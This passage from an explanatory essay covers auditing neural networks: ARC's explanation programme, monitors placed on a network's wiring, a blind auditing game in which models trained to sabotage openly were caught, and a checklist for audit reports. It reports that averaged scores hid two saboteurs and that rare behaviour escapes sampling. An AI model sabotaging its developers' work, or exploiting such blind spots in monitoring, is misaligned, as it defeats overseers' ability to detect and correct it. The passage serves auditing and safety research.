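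In a 2026 reply on the same page, a researcher who had returned to ARC says that it now aims to explain everything about the computation itself and to accept brute facts only about the data. It prefers simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", to ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model. The explanation no longer has to include unimportant details, because the estimator can compute them when it has time. This answers part of the objection, but the researcher concedes that the overall programme now looks much more ambitious.

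Another ARC researcher replying there was most concerned about false alarms in anomaly detection and about small probabilities getting lost in an estimator's noise. If an estimate may be off by one in a million, it can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from zero. Auditors can't count on these methods yet. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He thinks the odds are "less than 50-50" that finding explanations is about as tractable as training networks. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

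### When partial structure is enough

Complete explanations of neural networks are hard to find, but an auditor often needs only one fact about a network's structure. So a commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* was reasonable to ask for a less ambitious programme that improves and tests the assumptions behind an analysis of a model instead of seeking a universal theory.

In the two-path network, for example, both paths lead to the final OR. A monitor on the OR catches every output of 1, even if the auditor doesn't know how many paths feed it or what they compute. The auditor can leave everything else out on the basis of the wiring alone. The same argument works in a transformer if every route to the behaviour passes through the place the auditor monitors. This is easier to establish when that place is later in the network, but a monitor at the very end does little more than read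 the output.

An audit can even succeed with no account of the mechanism. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with a blind auditing game, a format from Marks and others (2025). A human auditor examined five models, three of which had been made to sabotage the company's work openly. An automated agent had produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models at work. Within two hours, the auditor identified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

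This is good evidence that behaviour alone can answer some audit questions, but average scores can hide sabotage. The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had average scores much like those of the harmless models, but the auditor found plain evidence of sabotage by reading their highest-scoring transcripts. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 scores 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2. The average is 2.008, too close to 2 for anyone to notice, but sorting the transcripts by score puts the one that scored 10 at the top.

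The method also depends on how often the behaviour occurs. In 2,100 independent transcripts, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 has an 88% chance of appearing at least once, while one that occurs once in a million has a 0.2% chance. Treutlein and colleagues leave subtler and concealed sabotage to future work. They also note that the harmless models in the game behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

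Partial structure is enough when the auditor can show that the missing parts don't affect the answer. The auditor may show this from the wiring, as with the OR, or by proving a limit on the missing parts' effect, as in a compact proof. A test may also be enough if it covers the inputs and changes that the decision involves. An average match between the shorter explanation and the network is not enough for questions about removal, monitoring or rare harm.

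### What an audit report should state

Anyone who relies on an audit needs to know how its authors used the explanation. A report should state:

1. **The question and the decision that depends on it.** "Can we stop this behaviour by removing these heads?" is a usable question. "Do we understand this behaviour?" is not, because it doesn't determine which omissions matter.
2. **The inputs.** The report should give their source, their number and whether they were independent. If there were no failures, it should give the upper limit on the failure rate, such as 3 in 100,000, and never report the rate as zero.
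3. **The length and its rivals.** The count should include the mapping to the network, and the report should name the description language. Barez and colleagues list it as an open problem how to assess confidence when several descriptions explain the same behaviour. Until someone solves it, a list of the rival explanations and the experiments that would separate them is more informative than a single confidence figure.
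4. **The interventions.** Readers need to know which parts the auditors removed, which they removed together, and what values they put in their place. The replacement values can change the result. When Shi and colleagues used values from corrupted prompts, knocking out the whole model sometimes did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone, a pattern that disappeared when they used zeros.
5. **The worst case found, and the search that found it.** A maximum over 1,000 random inputs supports much less than a maximum after a long search aimed at failures. The report should include the failing inputs themselves, since a pattern among them may point to a missing part.
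6. **What the explanation leaves out, and why that is acceptable here.** The authors should say whether the reason is the wiring, a proof, a test or an assumption. An assumption that no further structure exists, like the one in surprise accounting, belongs in this list even if nobody has found evidence against it.
7. **Uses that the evidence doesn't support.** For the name-moving circuit, the report could say that the three name movers normally supply the answer in the sentences tested. It should add that removing them does not stop GPT-2 small from giving the right name, and that nobody should use them as an off switch.
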